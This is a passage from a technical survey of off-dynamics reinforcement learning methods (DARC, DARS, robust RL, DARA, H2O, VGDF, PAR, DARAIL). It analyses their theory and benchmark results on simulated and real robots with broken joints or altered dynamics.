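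Eysenbach and colleagues introduce the support assumption because, without it, the best target behaviour might be impossible to practise in the source. Their proof doesn't use this assumption. It requires D(π*) to be small, which can hold even if some target transitions are impossible in the source, as long as the best policy rarely or never makes them. This is consistent with DARC's success with the half cheetah and the wall.

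### The weight, the classifiers and a bound without assumptions

In this theorem, ε is the divergence of the policy DARC finds, so a designer can control it only indirectly, through the weight of the correction. A larger weight generally gives a smaller ε and a tighter bound, but it also shrinks the no-exploit set, which may then exclude every policy that does the task well. Checking this beforehand requires knowing something about the best target policy.

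The theorem also assumes that the corrections are exact and that training finds the best possible policy. An error of 0.01 per step in the estimated correction can add up to 10 over 1,000 steps, which is 80 times the total divergence the theorem allows. The proof does not cover such errors, or a neural network that stops improving before it reaches the optimum.

Another result in the same paper needs no assumption about π*. For any policy,

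log E_target[exp(return)] ≥ E_source[return + sum of Δr].

The exact corrected return in the source is therefore a lower bound on a quantity in the target that weights rare successes very heavily, so a high corrected return does not guarantee a high average return. For example, if a policy earns 20 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest, its average return is 0.2, but that quantity is about 15.4. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that maximising the lower bound may still avoid some of the risk-seeking behaviour that would come from maximising the quantity directly.

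### The theorem for skills

The guarantee for DARS concerns a probability distribution over goals and trajectories. Let p* be the desired distribution in the target, in which trajectories that achieve their goals well are more likely. Liu and colleagues prove that

KL(DARS in the target, p*) ≤ KL(best policy in the target, p*) + 2√(2ε/β) L_max.

L_max is the largest absolute difference between the log probability of a trajectory under p* and under the policy. The proof uses the same argument as DARC's, with a divergence in place of the return.

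The result does not directly bound how often a skill reaches its goal, but Pinsker's inequality can give such a bound if the total divergence is small. At a divergence of 0.02, the probability of any event, including reaching the goal, differs by at most 0.1 from its probability under p*. At 2 or more, the inequality gives no useful bound. With L_max = 10, ε/β must be at most 0.0000125 for the whole episode to keep even the theorem's extra term below 0.1. L_max can also be infinite, for the same reason as R_max.

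One step of the proof is wrong as written, although the final theorem survives. If π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities, then for one goal and given dynamics, the log ratio between the policy's distribution and the desired one is

log π(τ) − return(τ) + log Z.

The dynamics terms have cancelled, but Z, the constant that makes the desired probabilities add up to 1, still depends on the dynamics. Liu and colleagues replace the target's log ratio with the source's as if the two were equal. Suppose an episode is one attempt to lift a leg, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the attempt succeeds 90% of the time in the source and 50% in the target. Then log Z is 0.93 in the source and 0.62 in the target.

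Their lemma about how much one policy's divergence from p* can change between domains is therefore off by the difference between these constants. The theorem applies the lemma twice, to the DARS policy when going from source to target and to the best policy when going from target to source. The difference appears with opposite signs in the two applications, so it cancels if both domains use the same goals and the same reward for achieving them, as the theorem assumes.

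The bound contains √(ε/β), so raising β does not tighten it when ε must rise in proportion to satisfy the condition on the best target policy. If that policy has a divergence of 0.1, for example, then ε must be at least 1 at β = 10 and 5 at β = 50, so ε/β cannot fall below 0.1 in either case.

### A minimum return for a whole set of targets

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning considers all dynamics whose next-state probabilities are within a distance ρ of the source's, where the designer chooses ρ. A policy's robust value is its expected return under the worst dynamics in this set. If the real target is in the set, the policy's expected return there is at least its robust value. Training needs no target data, but the designer has to choose ρ without such data.

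*Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) measures the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a leg lifts 90% of the time in the source and 50% in the target, the distance is 0.4. Suppose a successful lift leads to a state with value 10, a failed lift to one with value 4 and a fall to one with value 0. The source never produces a fall at this step, so its average value is 9.4. With ρ = 0.1, the worst dynamics allowed replace successes with falls in 10% of all attempts, which lowers the average to 8.4.

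The fall in this example is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the robot can never leave. Liu and Xu assume that such a state exists. Otherwise the worst dynamics might send the robot to a state it never visited in the source, where it cannot learn what to do. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2024) shows that without further assumptions the average loss in hard cases stays proportional to ρH however long training lasts, where H is the number of steps in an episode. A fail state removes this difficulty because there is nothing to learn about it. The rule that ends the ant's episode when it falls resembles a fail state, but the half cheetah has no equivalent.

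Both papers also assume that the dynamics are linear in d known features. Each transition is a mixture of d basic next-state distributions, weighted by the features, and the worst case is taken over changes of up to ρ in each basic distribution. Their final rates for this model also require every policy to produce sufficiently varied features at every step. This is a demanding condition because it must hold even for policies that keep a robot standing still.

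*Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) uses recorded source data instead of exploration. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploration but does not assume a fail state. Its results are for problems with finite numbers of states and actions.

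The table gives the average shortfall from the best robust policy after K episodes, or with K recorded episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C measures how hard the source is to explore.

| Result | Main conditions | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xu, finite problem | Fail state | √(H⁴S³A³/K) |
| Liu and Xu, linear dynamics | Fail state, varied features | d²H²/√K |
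| Liu, Wang and Xu, linear dynamics | Fail state, varied features, d ≥ H, very large K | dH × min(1/ρ, H)/√K |
| Liu and Xu, recorded data | Linear dynamics, data that cover the relevant states | dH × min(1/ρ, H)/√K |
| He and colleagues, finite problem | Limited C | √(C S³AH⁴/K) |

All of these shortfalls shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving one takes four times as many episodes. Liu, Wang and Xu also prove that no algorithm can improve on their rate by more than a factor of about √H. But their full bound has another term, d¹⁵H¹³/K, which the table leaves out because it becomes negligible as K grows. With d = H = 10 and ρ = 1, the term becomes negligible only after more than 10⁵¹ episodes if the hidden constants are similar, so the bound does not establish the faster rate for any realistic amount of training.

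The term min(1/ρ, H) reflects how quickly the worst case limits a policy's return. With a fail state, the worst dynamics can add a fall with probability ρ at every step, so if the reward per step is at most 1, the robust value cannot exceed 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.1, the best possible guarantee is 10, even in an episode of 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 500 in the same episode would require ρ to be about 0.0016 or less. The robust guarantee is therefore also very weak over long episodes unless the dynamics barely change.

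Such a set handles a dead joint poorly. Without noise, the total variation distance between the dead joint and the healthy one is 1 for any command that would have moved the joint, so the set needs ρ = 1 there to include the failure. A set with ρ = 1 everywhere contains all possible dynamics. Liu and Xu let ρ differ between parts of the dynamics, which could limit the large ρ to one joint if the features separated it from the others. The designer would then need to know which joint might fail.

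In the small simulated test, with five states and three steps, the ordinary policy did better when the target was close to the source and much worse when the shift was moderate or large.

In the result of He and colleagues, C measures how much more often a policy can visit a state under the worst-case dynamics than in the source. It is the largest ratio of the two visit frequencies over all policies, steps and states. If a robot falls into a certain posture in one source episode in a million but in half of the worst-case episodes, C is at least 500,000, and the robot would need very many source episodes to learn what to do in that posture. He and colleagues prove that dependence on C is unavoidable, and they construct problems in which C grows exponentially with the number of actions.

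Their results also cover sets defined by KL divergence, this time with the target as the first argument. Such a set can contain only dynamics whose outcomes are all possible in the source, so every member satisfies the support assumption. A dead joint without noise is therefore outside the set, however large the designer makes it.

Later work keeps the same objective. *ORVIT* (2025) measures learning by the total shortfall over all training episodes, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the problem beyond linear models.

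The Wasserstein distance, used in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), suits deterministic robots better. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a joint dies and there is no noise, this is the distance between the next state with the healthy joint and the next state with the dead one. A small fault therefore counts as a small shift, even though a classifier could detect it perfectly.

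The method learns from data recorded in the source and target domains. It values each source transition as if it had led to the worst state within a radius δ of the recorded next state. If every next state the target could produce lies within that radius, the learned value is a lower bound on the policy's return in the target. The bound still holds if the target changes further, as long as its next states stay within the radius.

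However, the learned value can be too low by up to 2γδK_Q/(1 − γ), where K_Q limits how sharply values change between nearby states. At γ = 0.99, this is 198 δK_Q. To avoid excessive caution, the practical algorithm uses the worst of several learned models' predictions of the target's next state instead of searching the whole neighbourhood. The lower bound then depends on whether those predictions include the bad outcomes that the target can produce.

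## 2022 to 2024: fixed datasets and other measures of the dynamics gap

DARC and DARS must repeatedly run partly trained policies on the target robot. If the robot is fragile or expensive, the only target data may be a recording of past runs, and sometimes the source data is recorded too. Two methods from 2022, DARA and H2O, applied DARC's classifiers to recorded data. VGDF (2023) and PAR (2024) dropped the classifiers, because a transition that clearly comes from the source may still be useful for training.

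### Why recorded data inflate value estimates

An offline dataset is a fixed set of recorded transitions to which the learner cannot add. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. A standard way to train it is to move each estimate towards

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The dataset contains only some of the possible actions in each state. The network extrapolates the values of the others, and taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. Suppose ten unseen actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.5 on average. That error spreads to the estimate for the previous state, and then to earlier ones. If every update added new errors of this size, the estimates at γ = 0.99 would settle about 150 too high.

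A learner that can act would try an overrated action, see it fail and lower the estimate, but an offline learner cannot test it. The policy compounds the error by choosing the actions with the highest estimates, as Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*.

Conservative offline methods hold these estimates down or keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, adds a term to the critic's loss:

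α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions).

Minimising this term lowers the value of actions the policy favours and raises the value of recorded actions. The policy then prefers an unrecorded action only if the other evidence for it is strong.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates an unseen action during training. It fits a separate network, V(s), to the Q-values of recorded actions, using a lopsided squared loss:

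|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. A higher τ gives more weight to the better actions. If the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and 10 equally often, V is 7 at τ = 0.7 and 9 at τ = 0.9, and it approaches 10 as τ approaches 1.

The critic is then trained to predict r + γV(s′). This step averages over next states, so one lucky outcome does not inflate an action's estimated value. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with a weight that grows exponentially with Q − V.

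CQL and IQL don't protect against recorded next states that are wrong for the target. They favour actions that appear in the recording, even if the target would respond to them differently. A recording of a healthy ant contains many commands to a hinge that may not work in the target, and IQL would treat them like any other recorded action.

### Correcting the rewards in a recording

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, start from a large recording of the source and a small one of the target. Their method, dynamics-aware reward augmentation, trains DARC's two classifiers to tell the recordings apart. It then changes each source reward once, before the policy starts to learn:

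r ← r + η Δr,

where η sets the weight of the correction. Any offline method can then learn from the two recordings together. The target recording needs rewards only if the policy also trains on it.

In one example, a joint in an ant's right back leg could turn 0.52 radians (about 30°) each way in the source but only half as far in the target. The learned correction was negative for source transitions that took the joint past the target's limit and positive for those that stayed within it.

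The main tests changed a robot's body mass or added noise to its joints. The target data came from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the target data and added a full-sized source recording of the same quality. The table shows results for a two-legged walker with changed body mass, trained with CQL. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of medium and expert runs.

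| Recording | All target data | A tenth | A tenth plus source | The same with DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 79.2 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium-replay | 26.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Medium-expert | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

The correction made a large difference only with the medium-expert data. With the medium data, adding uncorrected source transitions had already closed the gap. With the medium-replay data, adding those transitions hurt performance, and the correction did not undo the harm. Over the wider set of tests, DARA did better than fine-tuning on the small target recording in 67 comparisons and worse in 13.

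A change in mass affects every movement, and DARC had performed poorly on such shifts. DARA may have performed better because its policy also trained on target transitions. On a real four-legged robot, the recordings contained no rewards, so the policy could train only on corrected source data. The average distance it covered on a course with stairs rose by 22% to 59%.

The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, because a finite recording can never match random dynamics exactly. But without noise, the exact Δr for a source transition is either zero or minus infinity. In practice, Liu and colleagues clip the correction to between −10 and 10. In the one-joint example, this reduces the penalty for a dead joint at σ = 0.1 from 50 to 10 per step. At σ = 0.01, a joint that has lost only a tenth of its strength also gets a penalty of 10, so the correction no longer distinguishes a dead joint from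 a slightly weak one.

A fixed dataset adds another difficulty because each recorded action commands all the joints at once. DARC's policy can avoid the penalty by trying the same seven useful torques with zero torque at the dead hinge. An offline learner may have no example of that action, because the healthy ant nearly always used that hinge. The penalty then applies to the seven useful torques as well as the one at the dead hinge.

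The classifiers seem to be a reasonable way to estimate the ratio. Liu and colleagues also tried learning a model of each domain and dividing one model's predicted probability by the other's. The classifiers led to the higher score in 16 of 24 comparisons on the hopper.

### A real recording and a live simulator

*When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents H2O, a hybrid offline-and-online method that combines a fixed dataset from the real robot with online training in a simulator. Unlike DARC, H2O also trains the critic on the real transitions, so the dataset must include rewards.

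The critic minimises

β × [log Σ ω(s, a) exp Q(s, a) − average Q over the real data]
+ ½ × (squared error on real data)
+ ½ × (squared error on simulated data × P_target / P_source).

The errors measure how far Q is from its training target. DARC's classifiers supply the ratio in the last line. The gap at each state and action is the KL divergence of the simulator's next-state distribution from the real one, which equals the average of −Δr. Dividing each gap by the sum of all the gaps gives ω. The first line therefore lowers values where the simulator is least accurate and raises them on real data.

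Importance weighting alone can leave the critic overestimating an action whose weight is near zero. H2O's first line compensates by lowering the action's value even when the critic learns nothing from the transition itself.

Niu and colleagues treated the standard half cheetah as the real robot and altered the simulator. With doubled gravity and the medium dataset, H2O scored a return of 7,085, compared with 6,066 for CQL trained on the dataset alone, 5,011 for DARC and 4,513 for SAC trained in the simulator alone. They tested three simulator changes with each of three datasets. H2O did best in six of the nine combinations, and DARC did best in the three that used medium-expert data. Two of those three were nearly ties, but with reduced friction DARC scored 9,038 and H2O scored 6,745.

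They also removed parts of the method in one setting, doubled gravity with medium-replay data.

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| Full H2O | 6,813 |
| Same ω everywhere | 6,675 |
| No lowering or raising of values | 6,501 |
| No importance weights | 4,721 |

Most of the improvement came from the importance weights. This fits the archery example, because gravity, like the wind there, affects almost every movement, so there are few unaffected movements that a penalty could steer the policy towards.

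The real-world test used a two-wheeled balancing robot and 100,000 transitions recorded from a human operator. In the task of standing still, the robot was steady after 11 seconds under H2O's policy. It hit the ground at 12 seconds under CQL's policy and failed almost immediately under those from DARC and SAC.

One weakness of the gap estimate is that ω measures each gap as a share of the total gap, so halving every gap leaves ω unchanged. An almost perfect simulator therefore gets the same ω as a bad one if their gaps are in the same proportions, and only the importance weights reflect the improvement.

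The other problem is that the KL divergence is an average over many possible next states, while the simulator provides only one for each recorded action. H2O samples random points around that next state, with the same spread as the states in the whole real recording. In the one-joint example, the joint's positions might have a standard deviation of 1 across the recording, ten times the single-step noise of σ = 0.1. For a command of 1, exact ratios would still give the correct gap of 50 on average, but the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 100 with one point and 33 with ten. Most of the points would also be far from the classifiers' training data.

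*H2O+* (2023) describes the explicit gap measure as computationally demanding and prone to error, and the CQL-style penalty as too conservative. A policy that later trains in the simulator can't improve until the low values produced by the penalty are corrected.

### Comparing what the next states are worth

In the earlier two-door example, DARC avoided door A even though both rooms behind it gave the same reward. Value-guided data filtering (VGDF), the method of *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, would treat the two outcomes as equivalent. It rests on the bound

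J_target(π) ≥ J_source(π) − γ/(1 − γ) × E |E_source V(s′) − E_target V(s′)|,

where J is the expected return, V(s′) is the value of the next state in the target, and the outer average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the source. Next states can differ completely without loosening the bound, as long as they are worth the same on average.

VGDF needs a source simulator or recording, and about 100,000 live steps with rewards in the target. For each batch, it does the following:

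1. Train several models of the target dynamics on target transitions.
2. Take a source state and action, predict the target's next state with each model, and let the critic value each prediction.
3. Calculate the mean m and variance v of these values. The score of the source transition is the normal density N(V(s′_source); m, v), where s′_source is the next state that actually followed in the source.
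4. Keep the quarter of source transitions with the highest scores, and train the critic on them together with the target transitions.

A separate policy collects the data in the source domain. It uses the higher of two value estimates, so it tends to try actions that might be good.

In the dead-joint example, a command of 1 would move the joint by about 1 in the source. At σ = 0.1, DARC's average penalty is 50 whatever the joint is for. Suppose the critic adds k × x′ to the value of a state with the joint at x′, and the rest of the body gives the predicted values a standard deviation of 0.5. If the joint drives the robot forward and k = 5, the source's next state is worth 5 more than the target's. This puts it about seven standard deviations from the mean, so VGDF discards the transition. If the joint's position has no effect on later reward, k = 0 and the values agree, so VGDF is likely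 to keep the transition. The critic can then learn from the rest of that step, including the commands to the other joints.

The same thing happened in a small grid where four important moves led to different states in the two domains. DARC gave those moves such low values that its policy never left the first room. VGDF kept the moves because the states they led to had similar values in the target domain, and its policy reached the goal.

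In the most relevant test for recorded data, the source data was a medium dataset from D4RL, and the learner had 100,000 live steps in the target. VGDF also imitated the recorded actions in this test. The researchers compared it with H2O, which was also run with recorded source data and a live target.

| Change in the target | H2O | VGDF |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, restricted back thigh | 5,761 | 4,834 |
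| Walker, restricted right thigh | 3,743 | 3,000 |
| Hopper, restricted hips | 2,435 | 2,785 |
| Half cheetah, no thighs | 3,023 | 3,910 |
| Walker, no right thigh | 2,600 | 3,293 |
| Hopper, short feet | 868 | 3,060 |

H2O did better on two of the three robots with restricted joints, and VGDF did better on all three with altered limbs. In a separate test with a live source, keeping all the source data worked exceptionally well for restricted joints but failed for altered limbs. Filtering the source data may therefore add little when joint damage is mild. The researchers attribute this to restricted joints changing the dynamics less than altered limbs do. By their own measure, however, the ant with altered limbs was closer to the source than the ant with restricted joints.

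VGDF depends on a critic and a set of models that are inaccurate early in training, and the models remain inaccurate wherever target data are scarce. It also keeps a quarter of each batch regardless of how well the domains match, so it would discard three quarters of the usable data even if the domains were identical.

Scoring values by their likelihood has a subtler problem. If only the joint's position varied, its noise would give the predicted values a standard deviation of k × 0.1. The value of the source's next state would then be ten standard deviations from the mean, whether it was 5 higher or 0.005 higher. VGDF can therefore reject harmless differences, for much the same reason as DARC, when its models are very confident and little else varies.

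### Prediction errors in a learned representation

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, return to changing the reward but measure the gap differently. Their method, PAR, trains two networks on target transitions only. The first, f, converts a state into a list of numbers. The second, g, receives f(s) and the action and predicts f(s′). Each source reward then becomes

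r ← r − β × (g(f(s), a) − f(s′))²,

where β sets the weight of the penalty and the square is taken over the whole list. A source transition keeps nearly all its reward if it follows the pattern learned from the target. SAC then trains on transitions from both domains, with an added imitation term if the source is a recording. Like VGDF, PAR needs live target steps with rewards.

If f simply passes on the position of the dead joint, g learns to predict that it stays at x. The average penalty in the source is then

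β × (u² + σ²).

For u = 1 and σ = 0.1, this penalty is 1.01β. It approaches β as the noise shrinks, whereas DARC's penalty grows without limit. For a joint that has lost a tenth of its strength, the penalty is only about 0.01β at low noise, so it reflects the size of the fault instead of how easy the fault is to detect.

Lyu and colleagues tested PAR with fixed source datasets on four robots, using two changes to each body and three levels of dataset quality. PAR had the highest return in 17 of the 24 cases, including 9 of the 12 with restricted joints. On an ant with restricted hips and a medium-quality dataset, PAR's return was 3,324, compared with 2,704 for H2O and 1,713 for VGDF. Its largest lead was on a half cheetah without thighs, where its return was 10,517, compared with 2,740 for VGDF, the next best method.

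Some of these comparisons need care. The VGDF scores for the half cheetah, hopper and walker with medium recordings are identical to those in the VGDF paper, but one of the hoppers is listed with short feet in that paper and a big head in this one. Either a label is wrong or the two methods controlled different robots.

PAR's penalty is most clearly misleading when the dynamics are noisy. A healthy joint with σ = 1 would have an average penalty of β, because g cannot predict the random part of its movement. If larger commands made the joint noisier, PAR would needlessly discourage them. *DADiff* (2026) found that PAR's performance dropped significantly as the dynamics became more random. It attributes this to an assumption in PAR's theory that each state-action pair has a unique representation. The calculation here suggests a simpler cause, which is that noise directly affects the penalty.

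PAR also has no equivalent of DARC's state-action classifier. If the source robot reaches a posture that is missing from the target data, g may predict badly there and produce a penalty even if the dynamics are the same. This could be one reason PAR did less well with some medium-replay recordings, which contain widely varied behaviour. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but do not test this explanation.

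The scale of the representation is arbitrary too. Doubling all its numbers would quadruple the penalty, so nobody can choose β from the robot's physics. Lyu and colleagues set β by hand and found that the best value depended on the task.

### One joint under four measures

The table compares the methods on the one-joint example. It assumes a command of 1, exact classifiers and models, and a representation that preserves the joint's position. Where that position matters, k = 5, and the rest of the body again adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to the predicted values. DARA's column uses η = 1.

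| Joint in the target | DARA: change in reward | H2O: typical weight | VGDF: average gap in value, in standard deviations | PAR: average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, position matters, σ = 0.1 | −10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 7.1 | 1.01β |
| Dead, position irrelevant, σ = 0.1 | −10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.01β |
| A tenth weaker, position matters, σ = 0.01 | −10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1.0 | 0.01β |
| Healthy, position matters, σ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00β |

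DARA and H2O estimate the actual ratio, so they correctly identify the healthy joint however noisy it is. But they treat the three faulty joints alike, and H2O practically discards data from a joint that still has nine tenths of its strength. PAR correctly treats this fault as small but cannot distinguish a dead joint from a noisy healthy one. It also penalises the dead joint whose position is irrelevant, because its networks don't use the reward.

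VGDF gives the most sensible result in every row, but it also needs the most accurate information. Its column assumes that the critic can already estimate the value of the joint's position in the target environment, which is much of what the robot has to learn. A cruder measure may be safer for a robot with very little target data.

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise object that classifier-based measures assume the two domains are similar enough for transfer. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* proves that, whatever measure is used, recorded data from changed dynamics do not in general reduce the amount of target experience a learner needs if it has no information about the shift, even when the shift is subtle. If the learner knows in advance how large the shift is, the paper's algorithm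 can beat learning from the target alone. The designers of the four methods here don't have that knowledge, so they choose settings such as η, β or the quarter of transitions to keep, and a poor choice can make the source data useless or harmful.

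## 2024: when the broken joint is in the simulator

The tests described so far nearly always damaged the target robot. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Yihong Guo and four colleagues tested the reverse case, in which a joint was disabled in the source but worked in the target. A laboratory could face this problem if its old robot has a weak motor and its new one does not, or if its simulator leaves out something the real robot can do. Eysenbach and colleagues had excluded such cases through DARC's support assumption.

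### Lower returns on the healthier robot

Guo and colleagues held one joint's torque at zero in the source, for example at the half cheetah's back thigh. For the ant and the two-legged walker, they zeroed the torque with a probability of 0.8 at each step, so the joint still worked about a fifth of the time. In a separate test, every joint worked in both domains, but gravity in the target was 1.5 times normal. The table shows DARC's average returns. Its last column gives the return they list as optimal, presumably from training directly in the target.

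| Change and robot | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | Listed optimum in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken source, half cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 8,543 |
| Broken source, ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 6,183 |
| Broken source, walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 3,899 |
| Broken source, reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −7.2 |
| Stronger gravity, half cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 6,894 |
| Stronger gravity, ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 |
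| Stronger gravity, walker | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 |
| Stronger gravity, reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −8.3 |

The half cheetah lost 41% of its return when the policy moved to a robot with an extra working joint, the walker 31% and the ant 18%. The walker and ant would have lost more if the joint had never worked in the source, because DARC's target return on both was then close to zero. Its source return was also much lower. Guo and colleagues chose the probability of 0.8 because their own method needs good source behaviour to copy.

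They also repeated the original arrangement, with the broken joint in the target. DARC's returns in the two domains were then very similar.

### Good trajectories from the wrong commands

DARC makes the policy's trajectories in the source resemble good trajectories in the target, but the same policy may not produce those trajectories in the target. On the archery range, for example, a policy trained with the average correction aims 0.8° to the left outdoors, and the wind carries its arrows to the centre on average. The outdoor results look right because good indoor arrows also land in the centre, but the same aim misses by about 1 m indoors.

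No action avoids stronger gravity either, so the half cheetah's drop from 4,897 to 653 is not surprising. The dead-joint case is less straightforward, because the policy could avoid the mismatch by sending that joint no torque.

### The one-joint calculation with the domains swapped

In the single-joint example, the source joint is now dead, so x′ = x + ε, while the target joint works, so x′ = x + u + ε. The correction becomes

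Δr = [(x′ − x)² − (x′ − x − u)²] / (2σ²).

In the source x′ − x equals ε, which turns this into (2uε − u²) / (2σ²). Its mean is

−u² / (2σ²).

The penalty is again 50 for a command of 1 at σ = 0.1, so the correction discourages using a working joint as strongly as it discouraged using a dead one. Previously, the reward for movement raised the best command slightly above zero. Now the joint cannot move in the source, so commanding it brings no reward and the best command is exactly zero, with the usual spread of σ from the entropy bonus.

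If each unit of movement earns a reward of 1 and commands range from −1 to 1, the best target policy earns about 1 per step, while DARC's policy earns about 0 in both the source and the target. The exact correction therefore predicts that DARC will earn less than the best target policy, which fits the gap between DARC's source returns and most of the listed optima. It does not predict that DARC's return will drop from source to target.

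An appendix by Guo and colleagues offers an explanation for the drop. The trained policy sends arbitrary torques to the broken joint. These have no effect in the source, where the joint is broken, but they disturb the gait in the target. When the joint was broken in the target instead, the policy learned torques near zero. Guo and colleagues treat the arbitrary torques as a side effect of this setup and attribute the failure to a violated assumption, that the best target policy also does well in the source. That violation can explain why DARC falls short of the optimum, but not why its policy earns less in the target than in the source. The arbitrary torques can explain that drop.

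Those torques also imply that the learned correction was much weaker than the exact one. Noise in the classifiers' inputs may be partly responsible. Guo and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 1. In the one-joint example, the largest cuts the penalty from 50 to about 0.5. The entropy bonus then favours commands with a standard deviation of about 1, enough to cover the motor's whole range. If the joint works in the source, stray torques upset the gait there too, so training also favours keeping them small for that reason.

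Increasing the correction's weight to 1.5 or 2 narrowed the gap between the domains in most cases, but it also lowered the return in the target.

### Copying movements instead of torques

The proposed remedy, domain adaptation and reward augmented imitation learning (DARAIL), trains a second policy to reproduce DARC's source trajectories in the target. Imitation learning normally copies an expert's actions, but copying DARC's actions would only recreate DARC's policy. DARAIL therefore trains the new policy to match the sequence of states, using whatever actions produce it in the target.

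This is called imitation from observation. DARAIL builds on *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), which aims for the imitator's actions to have the same effect as the demonstrator's, even if the actions differ. A discriminator estimates whether pairs of consecutive states came from the imitator or the demonstrations, and the imitator gets a higher reward for pairs that resemble the demonstrations. The method uses pairs because matching single states can fail in cyclic tasks. For example, a robot running forwards might pass through many of the same poses as one running backwards, but in a different order.

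On the archery range, the demonstrations would show arrows landing in the centre. An indoor imitator could reproduce that only by aiming straight ahead.

DARAIL works as follows:

1. Train DARC and record 20 of its trajectories in the source.
2. Run the new policy in the source. For every 100 steps there, run it for one step in the target, without measuring the reward.
3. Train DARC's two classifiers on the new transitions and use them to estimate the importance weight ρ = P_target / P_source.
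4. Train the discriminator to estimate D, the probability that a pair of states came from the new policy rather than DARC's recordings. Each of the new policy's source transitions counts in proportion to ρ.
5. Train the new policy with SAC on its source transitions, using an augmented reward.

The weights let source transitions stand in for target ones. The augmented reward is

−log D + ρ × (r + log D),

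which can be rearranged as

(1 − ρ) × (−log D) + ρ × r.

At ρ = 0, the policy is rewarded only for resembling the demonstrations, and at ρ = 1 it receives only the task reward r.

Guo and colleagues compare this to the doubly robust estimator, which starts with a learned estimate of the reward and adds the weighted difference between the true reward and that estimate. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* describes the learned part of that estimator as a control variate, a related quantity that reduces noise. DARAIL only partly resembles the doubly robust estimator because it calculates −log D for next states from the source. Even with exact weights, a bias remains if those states resemble the demonstrations more or less than the target's next states do.

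In the half cheetah's simulator, one joint is always broken and there is no noise, so the exact ρ is 0 for any command that would have moved the joint and 1 for a command of zero. When ρ is 0, the policy gets a reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.7, if the discriminator outputs 0.5. When ρ is 1, it gets the task reward, which averages about 7 per step in a run with a return of 7,000. Using the exact ρ would therefore teach the policy to send the joint a command of zero.

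On the ant and walker, a transition has a weight of 5 if the joint obeyed a nonzero command and 0 if it did not. Averaged over both outcomes, the augmented reward is

r_obeyed + 0.8 × (log D_obeyed − log D_ignored).

The first term is the task reward that the command would earn in the target. The policy can therefore learn what the joint is useful for from the 20% of commands that the joint executes.

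### How much of the loss DARAIL recovered

The table compares returns in the target environment after training in a simulator with the broken joint. "Weighted training" is the importance-weighting baseline that Eysenbach and colleagues also tested. "Imitation only" is DARAIL without the task reward.

| Robot | DARC | Weighted training | Imitation only | DARAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 4,133 | 6,934 | 6,402 | 7,067 |
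| Ant | 4,280 | 2,753 | 3,239 | 5,357 |
| Walker | 2,669 | 3,881 | 2,330 | 4,366 |
| Reacher | −26.3 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 |

DARAIL had the highest average on all four robots, but weighted training nearly matched it on the half cheetah and reacher. Weighted training beat DARC on every robot except the ant. DARC had significantly outperformed weighted training in the original tests, where the joint was broken in the target.

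In the target, DARAIL's half cheetah did about as well as DARC's did in the source, where it had a dead thigh joint and a return of 6,995. The target robot can reproduce the dead joint exactly by applying zero torque there. Overriding that one command in DARC's policy should therefore raise its target return from 4,133 to about 6,995 without imitation learning. Guo and colleagues do not report this comparison, which would require knowing which joint was dead. The remaining gap to 8,543 reflects what the working joint could add, but the demonstrations never show it in use and a policy cannot practise using it in the source.

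The walker's score of 4,366 is above the listed optimum of 3,899, so that optimum is evidently not an upper limit. In another test, with the simulator's density setting increased by half, both DARC (8,833) and DARAIL (11,515) exceeded the half cheetah's listed optimum of 6,309.

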